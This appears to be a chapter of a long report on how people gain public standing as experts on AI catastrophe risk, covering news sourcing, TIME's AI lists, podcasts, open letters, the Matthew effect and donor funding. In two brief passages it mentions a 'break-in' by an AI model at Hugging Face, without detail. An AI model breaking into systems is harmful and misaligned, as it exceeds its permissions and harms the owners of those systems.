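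Reporters also ask experts for more than their research supports. In Danish newspapers, the use of researchers as sources rose sevenfold between 1961 and 2001, and researchers went from explaining their own results to mostly commenting on politics and current events. Similarly, a reporter who called a computer scientist after Coxon's resignation probably wanted to know whether Coxon was right, rather than to hear about the scientist's latest paper.

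Reporters' wish to present two sides causes a different problem. Tobacco companies exploited it for years by supplying experts who said the dangers of smoking were unproven, and reporters felt obliged to give them equal space. Reporters could have avoided this by following the evidence. On AI catastrophe, qualified people disagree, so quoting a worried researcher and an unworried one is often fair. But reporters want clear opinions, so they tend to choose people from the two ends. A researcher who puts the risk between 1 and 30 percent is a poor fit for a debate, even if she can explain why she can't narrow the range.

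Jon Kåre Time offers no solution, but he wants journalists to choose experts more deliberately. He suggests they learn from work on meta-expertise, the skill of judging experts. For an AI story, a reporter could start by asking whether an expert's comment draws on their own research.

### "We asked 5 experts"

Some articles confer expert status in their headlines. In October 2025 the website The Conversation published Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, with "We asked 5 experts" in the title. Three of the five said no. The University of Melbourne then carried the article on its Find an Expert site, where journalists might well look for someone to interview. The Conversation disclosed interests, which many news stories don't. Snoswell had been on a team that received research funding from OpenAI, which had since ended, and the other four declared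 no relevant ties.

A split of three to two shows very little about what experts in general think. Even with five experts drawn at random, exactly three noes would be only 2.3 times as likely if 70 percent of all experts would say no as if 30 percent would. The editors presumably chose people who were willing to write and could do so clearly. The question also forces a yes or no from people who may think in probabilities, and a researcher who puts the risk at 3 percent could honestly give either answer. The format is a reasonable way to collect five arguments, but readers learn almost nothing from the tally alone.

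### Who gets quoted about AI

Researchers who count sources in AI news coverage keep finding that industry supplies the most. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports a 2018 study of eight months of articles in six mainstream British outlets. A third of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior people. That was nearly twice the share for academia (which works out to about 17 percent) and six times the share for government. A later review, Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives 33 percent as industry's share of the individual sources rather than of the articles. Industry is well ahead on both measures.

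Industry's share was larger still in *The New York Times*. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people the newspaper quoted on AI worked in commercial technology. Of the people it mentioned, 61 percent did, and only 3.5 percent worked in civil society organizations. The researchers also noticed that the newspaper often presented industry people as "experts" and academics as "outside experts", which suggests that companies are the natural place to find expertise on AI.

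These figures don't show that reporters chose badly. Nearly 60 percent of the British articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, and a story about a product launch has to quote the company. Neither study gives separate figures for stories about catastrophe. But familiarity matters a lot when a reporter needs someone to comment on extinction, and years of product stories have made company leaders the most familiar names in AI.

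### TIME's list of influential people

Since 2023, TIME magazine's editors have chosen an annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, explains that they spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations to 100, and interviewed nearly everyone they picked. They wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies working on ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems. The next year, they also consulted people from the first list (TIME, 2024). Of the 100 people on the second list, 91 were new, even though asking past picks for names could easily have kept the same group in place.

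Company leaders have always taken up much of TIME's AI list. TIME (2023) counted 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the first list, and TIME (2024) counted 40 on the second. The editors now sort people into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), 22 of the 23 entries under Leaders are for people from companies. The exception is Arvind Raman, the acting head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of the 24 entries under Innovators are also for people who run or have founded companies.

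TIME has business ties to several of the companies whose people it lists:

| Tie | People on the list |
|---|---|
| Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought TIME in 2018 | Salesforce's chief scientist in 2024 and the head of its AI business in 2025 |
| OpenAI signed a multi-year content deal with TIME in June 2024 | Sam Altman, every year |
| Amazon has also made a deal with TIME | Its chief executive in 2025; its founder and the head of its cloud business in 2026 |
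| Cognizant and Qualcomm sponsored the 2025 dinner for people on the list | The chief executives of both companies in 2025 |

PBS's *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) reports Benioff's purchase of TIME and notes that he has repeatedly denied any part in editorial decisions. OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024) announced their content deal, and Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025) mentions TIME's deals with Amazon and others. TIME (2025) named the dinner's sponsors, and their chief executives appear under Leaders on the list that TIME (2025) published that August. TIME has been fairly open about these ties, and in 2023 it also disclosed that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies.

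The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, found no sign that sponsors influence the choice, but notes that TIME has built a business on industry events and that the list supplies the guests. Altman would be on any list of influential people in AI, with or without a contract. The head of Cognizant, an IT services company, is a less obvious choice. But the 2026 list also includes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that the development of superintelligence has to stop, and the publisher of *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI. TIME doesn't seem to be simply rewarding friends, but a place on the list is weaker evidence of a person's standing when their employer paid for the dinner.

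Readers make a bigger mistake when they take influence for knowledge. According to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), the magazine chose people for their influence on AI's development and direction. A person can have a lot of influence on AI and know very little about it. The State of AI contrasts Liang Mong Song, who helps run China's largest chip maker and whose decisions limit what the country can produce, with Paris Hilton, who is on the list because so many people hear what she says. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) treats a place on the list as something two chip company heads had earned and others hadn't. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) presented inclusion as an honor, and at least two companies sent press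 releases the day the 2026 list appeared. People then put the title in their biographies, usually without the criteria, and a parliamentary clerk who reads it may well assume that TIME tested what they know.

### Bestselling books and long interviews

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for some twenty years, mostly online and without a degree, before a wide public heard of him. In February 2023 he told the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that he expected AI to kill everyone, and the interview spread quickly. The next month TIME published his essay calling for a halt to training large models. Jacobs recalls that it led to a discussion in the White House press briefing room. More long interviews followed, and that September TIME put him on its first list of influential people in AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky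 co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller and led to more podcast and news program appearances for both of them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor became known for close to the opposite view. In 2019, slides from Narayanan's talk on "AI snake oil", meaning products that can't do what their sellers claim, spread widely online. He and Kapoor, his graduate student at Princeton, started a newsletter of that name. TIME put them on its 2023 list while they were still writing their book, which came out in 2024. Both later worked on the International AI Safety Report.

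In both cases each appearance probably made the next one easier to get, though the order of events doesn't prove it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also had editors looking for anyone who had thought about AI for years. The same publicity can raise people who contradict each other, so it isn't good evidence that either is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also had technical papers that other researchers could check. Those papers are better evidence of whether they understand machine learning than book sales, which mainly show that people wanted to read the book.

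Interviewers can gain standing in the same way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours in 2023. In 2024, TIME announced Patel as a speaker for talks at a Salesforce conference, along with Anthropic's president and the UN's technology envoy.

A long interview gives listeners much more evidence about a guest than a quotation in a news story does. Over three hours, they can hear whether he can explain an idea without notes, whether his later answers are consistent with his earlier ones, and whether he can state his opponents' best argument in a form they would accept. As in a debate, this is good evidence that he knows the arguments but much weaker evidence that he is right, and listeners don't hear what he leaves out. A guest who has been on many podcasts has also had practice answering the usual questions.

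How much a podcast interview reveals about a guest's expertise depends largely on the host. A host who has read the research can ask why an experiment supports the guest's conclusion, and listeners learn something from how the guest answers. If the host is unprepared, they mostly learn how fluent the guest is. On Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2025, the commentator Douglas Murray asked why Rogan so often invited "people who have appointed themselves experts who are not experts". Another guest, the comedian Dave Smith, had talked on the show for hours about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. As Jon Kåre Time recounts, Smith called Murray's attitude anti-democratic and said that outsiders had been right about school closures when credentialed experts were wrong. Outsiders are sometimes right, as Smith says, but listeners need some way to tell which ones are, and hours of unchallenged talk don't provide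 it.

### Signatures on open letters

People who organize an open letter confer expert status when they decide whose names to put at the top. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its website sorted the signatories into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it.

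| Signatories | May 2023 statement | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI | Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others |
| Heads of frontier companies | Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | None of those three |
| Politics and the military | A few politicians | Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist |
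| Entertainment and public life | A few names, little noticed | Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt |
| General public | Hundreds of selected names in all | More than 100,000 people |

The 2023 list is better evidence about the danger, because more of its prominent signatories had worked on AI. But the statement they signed is short enough that people could sign it for very different reasons. Altman and Hinton agreed that extinction deserved attention, but this doesn't mean they agreed on how likely it was. The three company heads are missing from the 2025 list, which may reflect their business interests, an honest belief that a ban would be a mistake, or both.

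The later statement recommends a policy, so other kinds of expertise are relevant too. Mullen probably knows more than most computer scientists about whether rival states would keep to a ban. The signatures of politicians and celebrities show the proposal has support across politics and public life, but they add almost nothing to the evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, so readers of the first already knew they were worried.

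Neither list can show what share of experts agree, because people who disagree don't sign. A hundred professors could be most of those who have studied the question or a small minority. A newspaper that reports "experts warn" based on such a list has let its organizers choose the newspaper's sources.

### When public exposure corrects mistakes

The best defense of this publicity is that it exposes people to correction. An unknown researcher can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, but thousands of people can point out a mistake that a famous one makes on a popular podcast.

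Public correction works when the claim is specific, when somebody who knows better has a reason to reply, and when the reply reaches the people who heard the mistake. Claims about credentials are specific. Journalists in Britain recently found that some experts quoted in national newspapers had false qualifications or didn't exist, which anyone could have checked by phone. A claim about what an AI model did in a test can be nearly as easy to correct if the company has published the results. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is much harder to correct because critics can only attack the argument, as many reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book did.

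Replies also tend to reach a different audience. Murray's complaint was unusual because he made it on Rogan's own program. More often, a critic replies in a newsletter that few of the original listeners read, while the next producer finds the popular interview and invites the same guest. Attention to the guest can therefore keep growing after a good rebuttal. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the more famous forecasters in his studies tended to be less accurate. A producer could help correct mistakes by beginning the second interview with the best objection to the first.

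## How early recognition brings more recognition

A guest who is well received on one podcast is easier to book on the next, and the same may be true of prizes, grants and seats on panels. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about more being given to those who already have. He defined it as well-known scientists getting more recognition than unknown scientists for comparable contributions.

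Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist recalled that before he was famous, it irritated him when better-known people got credit for things he had also worked out. He admitted that he was now probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton took such remarks seriously because the laureates were describing an advantage they themselves had. He had much less evidence about journals, and wrote that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favored famous names.

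### Better work, or only a better-known name

Recognition can bring more recognition by improving a person's work. A prizewinner gets a bigger laboratory and better students, and then produces better research. Merton noted that six American universities trained 22 percent of the country's new PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of those who went on to win Nobel Prizes. Those universities also attracted unusually promising students, so the figures don't show how much their resources contributed.

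Recognition can also bring more recognition when the work stays the same. Merton describes a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

A committee choosing an adviser on AI risk should consider whether a researcher's early appointment added to her knowledge or only gave her a title that other selectors recognized. If the appointment gave her access to unreleased models, she now knows more than her rivals, even if she got the appointment by luck, and later endorsements may reflect that knowledge. If it gave her only the title, the later endorsements add no new information about her.

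Merton also saw a use for the effect. A chemist at the time read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a familiar name could help readers find an important result sooner. Officials with a stack of reports about AI also need a shortcut like this. It works well if famous authors are usually the ones worth reading.

### Two equal commentators

A simple model shows how far luck alone can separate people. Ada and Ben are equally able commentators on AI risk, and newspapers have mentioned each once. Each new mention goes to either Ada or Ben, with a probability equal to that person's share of past mentions. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same color.

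The first new mention is equally likely to go to Ada or Ben. If Ada gets it, she has two of the three mentions, so her chance of getting the next is 2/3. The chance that she gets both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that Ben gets both is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each.

The same thing happens with any number of new mentions. If there are *n*, the probability of one particular order in which Ada gets *k* of them is

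*k*! (*n* − *k*)! ÷ (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. There are *n*! ÷ (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. Every split is equally likely. In the long run, Ada has a 20 percent chance of ending with at least 80 percent of the attention, and so does Ben. The chance that one of them does is therefore 40 percent, although they are equally good.

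Their shares also settle down. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calls it remarkable that the urn's long-run proportion is itself random. Someone who started reading the news after the first thousand mentions would see Ada get about 80 percent of the attention every year, and might well conclude that she was the better analyst.

Luck matters less when people start with established reputations. If Ada and Ben had begun with ten mentions each, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been about 0.3 percent rather than 40 percent. Few people had any public reputation for expertise on AI catastrophe when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the first few interviews after that may have had a lasting influence on who became well known.

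One way to add quality to the model is to make each person's chance of a mention proportional to their quality times their past mentions, as in *First to Market is not Everything* (2007). If Ada has any fixed advantage in quality, her share of mentions eventually approaches 100 percent. But if her advantage is only 10 percent, Ben still has about a 35 percent chance of being ahead after a thousand mentions. *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) studies another unfair urn, in which one color gains more balls per draw, but the other color can still lead early by luck. So a newspaper reader who judges by mentions could at first think Ben is better than Ada, and much later think Ada is vastly better than Ben, and be wrong both times.

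A few independent judges would make a large difference. If one editor in ten ignored past mentions and tossed a coin to choose between two equally good commentators, each commentator's share of mentions would slowly drift back toward half. Real editors also read what people write, so the plain urn model probably overstates the role of luck, though experiments would have to show by how much.

### How large the effect is

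Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), ran several copies of the same music market, which nobody can do with real reputations. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

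In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose independently, and different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, if the independent group's choices are a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. However, a government has more reason to look closely at the people it appoints than a teenager has to look closely at a song, because the teenager loses nothing by choosing badly.

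Reputation can also sway specialists doing a serious job. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or neither.

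When the paper carried Smith's name, 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when it carried no name and 65 percent when it carried Inoua's. This is a very large effect, though it comes from a single paper. Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions. They had the paper in front of them, so they had less reason to rely on a laureate's reputation than someone who had not yet opened it. When the invitation to review named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

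The effect on citations seems to be much smaller. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position that comes with a large research budget. The money could improve the scientists' later papers but not those already published, so the researchers matched 3,636 of the older papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Paired papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had drawn nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment.

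Overall, the appointment raised citations to the older papers only slightly. Papers published two years or more before it showed no clear gain. For papers from the year just before, the appointment added about 24 citations over the next ten years, while comparable papers averaged 68. That increase would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for work on newer topics, where readers have less information to judge by. AI catastrophe is a new topic on which good work is hard to recognize, so reputation may matter more there than the small average effect suggests.

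An early grant decision can also change what applicants do. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a €250,000 grant. Later, 26 percent of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in further funding, although their publications and citations showed no jump.

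Part of this gap arose because 59 percent of the narrow winners applied for the later grant, compared with 40 percent of the narrow losers. Winners who applied also succeeded more often. Their success rate works out to about 44 percent, compared with about 25 percent for losers who applied. Bol and colleagues suspect that reviewers gave credit for the earlier award, but add that the grant may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

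A much larger study found a smaller effect. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Among early applicants close to the funding line, 20 percent of those who won funding won again later, while 18 percent of those who missed out later won funding. The difference arose largely because the early winners applied more often, not because reviewers favored them. If the same is true of panels on AI, some people are missing from them because they never applied.

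### The same names on three panels

The UN and EU panels were chosen mainly from applicants, while the chair of the International AI Safety Report and his team presumably picked its writers. Bengio and colleagues list 60 people as the report's chair, writers and advisers, not counting government nominees and the secretariat. Six people appear on more than one of three lists: this one and the membership lists from the United Nations and the European Commission.

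| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yoshua Bengio** | Co-chair | Member | Chair |
| **Teresa Ludermir** | Member | | Senior adviser |
| **Bernhard Schölkopf** | Member | | Senior adviser |
| **Maksym Andriushchenko** | | Member | Chapter lead |
| **Charlotte Stix** | | Member | Writer |
| **Fredrik Heintz** | | Member | Senior adviser |

The three lists have 160 places but 153 people, because some people are on more than one list. A broader count of this overlap adds Balaraman Ravindran of the UN panel, who was India's nominee on the July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. It also adds six members of the EU panel who informally reviewed the report, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. That brings the overlap to 13 people, but an invitation to comment on a draft is a much weaker endorsement than a seat on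 a panel.

Bengio is the only person on both the UN and EU panels, which is less overlap than one might expect if a small group were choosing all the members. If both panels had been drawn at random from the same 2,600 people, they would have shared about one member (40 × 60 ÷ 2,600), compared with about six if the pool had been 400 people. The comparison is rough, because the EU reserves most of its places for Europeans and the two panels cover different subjects. Most members hold only one of these appointments, so there is little risk of counting the same recognition three times.

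The British government chose Bengio to lead the report more than two years before the UN and the Commission appointed him. In July 2025, the report's advisory panel included Amandeep Gill of the UN, whose office helped review applications for the UN's own panel, and Juha Heikkilä of the Commission's European AI Office. The UN and the Commission must therefore have known about the British choice. If they just followed it, their appointments add almost nothing to it, as with the foundation that copied the academy.

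But they had also been able to watch him work on two editions of the report, so his later appointments are some new evidence that he can lead an international assessment. They add hardly any evidence about his estimate of the danger, which remains untested, so on that question the three appointments should count as little more than one.

Something similar may be true of the other five, whom the report's team could judge by their contributions. Andriushchenko led a chapter before the Commission named him, and that work is worth reading regardless of the appointment. He and Schölkopf are both at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, so a recommendation from one wouldn't be very independent evidence about the other.

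Earlier honors also stay visible when someone receives a new one. The UN's short biography of Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, mentions his place on TIME's 2024 list of influential people in AI. That doesn't show that the list helped him get his UN seat, but anyone who reads the biography sees two endorsements, and TIME's was for influence.

### Whether they are simply the best

Selectors may keep choosing the same people because those people are the best candidates. If three careful selectors wanted the best machine learning researcher willing to chair a panel, all three could pick Bengio without copying anyone. Either merit or copying would lead to overlap, so we can't tell which caused it by counting shared names. Both can also play a part in one person's selection, if selectors notice him because he is famous and keep him because his work is good.

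The UN could help separate the two explanations if its reviewers kept scores. Researchers could then follow the applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected, as Bol and colleagues did. After five years, judges who didn't know who had been accepted could assess what each applicant had written since. If the panel members had received many more appointments but their work was no better, recognition alone would probably explain the difference. If their work had improved more, the panel's contacts and information may have helped them. If the two groups had fared about equally, the seat would have mattered little.

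Researchers could run a quicker test, like the one Azoulay and colleagues used, on essays about AI risk that panel members published before their appointment. They would match these with similar essays by unsuccessful applicants and check whether officials and reporters began to cite the members' essays more than the matched ones after the appointment. The essays didn't change, so a jump in citations would be due to the members' new status.

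Selectors could also have candidates' writing graded without names attached. They might, for example, ask for two pages on what a recent break-in by an AI model shows about the risk of losing control of AI. If people with several appointments still scored highest, that would support the view that they are the best. Graders might recognize a famous person's favorite argument, but the test is easy to run and could bring an unknown candidate to the selectors' attention.

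### Allowing for earlier recognition

A committee can start by sorting a long list of honors by date. It should then look for the earliest one given by someone who had examined the candidate's work on the question at issue. For Bengio, the British government's choice of him in 2023 comes closer to this than the Turing Award does, so the committee should find out why the government chose him and read what he had written about AI risk by then.

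A later honor deserves very little weight unless the people who gave it had seen something new, such as two years of the candidate running a team. Some later honors do reflect independent judgment, since a new title barely influenced the specialists who cited the older papers in Azoulay and colleagues' study. Selectors who skim hundreds of CVs are probably influenced more.

The hardest correction is to look for people earlier selectors passed over. Merton called their position the 41st chair, because the French Academy had only 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière, Rousseau or Proust. He thought Nobel juries seldom honored poor work, but that a fixed number of prizes would inevitably leave out people who were just as good. The UN panel also has 40 seats, and it rejected more than 2,500 applicants.

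Some of these people aren't hard to find. Junior authors may have done most of the work on a report chapter for which readers remember only the chair. The UN or the Commission could ask strong unsuccessful applicants for permission to pass on their names. Bol and colleagues suggest telling applicants how close they came, so that they don't give up. RoRI quotes Vincent Traag, who led its study, recommending the same to funders. People who never applied are harder to reach, but researchers who work on AI incidents could name the people they call when they are stuck.

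Before appointing a famous candidate, a committee could write down why she is suitable without mentioning her honors. It could then spend a few days looking for two lesser-known people who fit the description, and ask all three the same questions. If she gives the best answers, the committee can appoint her on that basis.

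## Whether funders created a class of AI risk experts

A grant can do more for a researcher than a prize, because it pays her salary while she becomes an expert. A few rich donors have paid for much of the research, training and advice on AI catastrophe. Critics say these donors created the experts governments now consult.

### Two claims in one accusation

The accusation that funders created a class of AI risk experts combines two claims. The first is that the people now known as AI risk experts wouldn't have that status without a few donors. The second is that the donors chose them for their conclusions. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Most astronomers would have other jobs if nobody funded telescopes, but nobody suspects the funders of choosing astronomers for their conclusions.

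A donor's choice of whom to fund can mislead an official even if every expert is honest and able. Suppose 200 of 1,000 equally good young researchers think an AI catastrophe is likely, and a donor funds 50 of these 200 but only 20 of the other 800. An official who meets only the funded researchers will find that 71 percent think a catastrophe is likely, though only 20 percent of all 1,000 do. If the donor had ignored opinions, about 14 of the 70 funded researchers would have held that view.

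Nobody in this example changed their mind for money. Some critics suspect that too, but it takes different evidence to show it.

### What the donors paid for

The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members prioritize preventing global catastrophes. Most of the sums below come from Bordelon's (2023) Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which traced Open Philanthropy's spending. The 2023 figure for Horizon comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and the figure for Redwood comes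 from Stan's (2026) *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

| Recipient | What it is | Grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier company | $30 million in 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nonprofit that pays fellows to work in government offices and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022, $11.8 million in 2023 |
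| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| RAND Corporation | Think tank that advises the US government | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Safety group that helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in | $36 million |

The dependence claim is most plausible for CSET. Almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy, and its experts have testified to Congress about existential risk from AI. RAND would exist without these grants, but the grants paid for work that made some of its staff prominent on the subject. In September 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

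Horizon's fellows work where members of Congress get much of their advice. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Bordelon found fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation, though Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations, reports that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Many of them would have looked for such jobs anyway, but a year in a senator's office must have helped them get one.

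In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how people enter this community. They describe web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions as practices that reinforce one another. A student might win an essay prize, get career advice from one of the judges, join a funded research group and later judge essays herself. Each step may reward good work, but if the judges, advisers and research leaders all think catastrophe is a serious danger, a student who disagrees will find it harder to become known among them.

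The donors are still expanding the field. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found new AI safety organizations. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement would fund coverage of AI. People sympathetic to the movement may therefore have paid for a study, the Senate fellow who summarizes it and the reporter who writes about it. A senator who encounters all three could easily mistake them for independent sources.

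### The critics and the people they accuse

The critics in Bordelon's reporting objected mainly to what the money led Congress to think about. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that concern about extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called such scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also thought it clever of the movement to recruit students, since opinions formed early tend to last. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests.

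Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the organization had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the people it funds on AI policy don't share its worries about catastrophe. RAND and CSET said that their funders don't control their conclusions.

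In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy selected people for their interest in the topic, but much weaker evidence that it selected them for their conclusions, since someone can study a risk and decide that it is small. Still, people who think a risk is imaginary rarely want to spend years on it, so a funder who selects for interest in catastrophic risks will usually get more worried people than one who selects for ability alone.

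Critics also suspect a financial motive. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and at the time of Bordelon's article a senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Some experts Open Philanthropy funded wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Raji thought licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Levine answered that such rules would burden the biggest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. Greed doesn't explain his giving as a whole well, because he has also funded warnings that could lead governments to restrict a company he invested in. He seems to believe those warnings, which makes it more likely that he prefers to fund people who agree with him.

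In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, made the broader accusation that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was to blame for Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

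Weiss-Blatt's total supports the dependence claim, but Sacks's argument about public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this gap to show what effect donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people should have been worrying about extinction.

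Some larger totals are misleading. The *New York Post* quoted a report by the Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, that put spending by a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive. By the report's own figures, about $611 million of that, roughly a tenth, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

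The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, warns against attacking the motives of people who raise an alarm. *Nature* had suggested in a 2023 editorial that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that people who stand to lose from a warning also have a motive to discredit whoever gives it. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. That is a good reason to listen to funded experts who warn of extinction, but not to accept their estimates. Price has a stake too, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he founded with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees.

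### What the AI industry pays for

Technology companies have long funded the academics who might criticize them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for universities. They found that more than half of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Most of these professors presumably worked on ordinary technical problems, so the companies had little reason to care about their views on AI catastrophe.

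Companies also influence researchers by hiring them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A student who offends the AI companies may therefore lose most of her job prospects as well as a grant.

Some company money goes directly to safety research. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. A company can fund excellent work this way and still favor questions that a better technique might answer over questions such as whether it should stop building larger models. This kind of funding again selects by topic, and it will tend to produce experts who think the problem is solvable.

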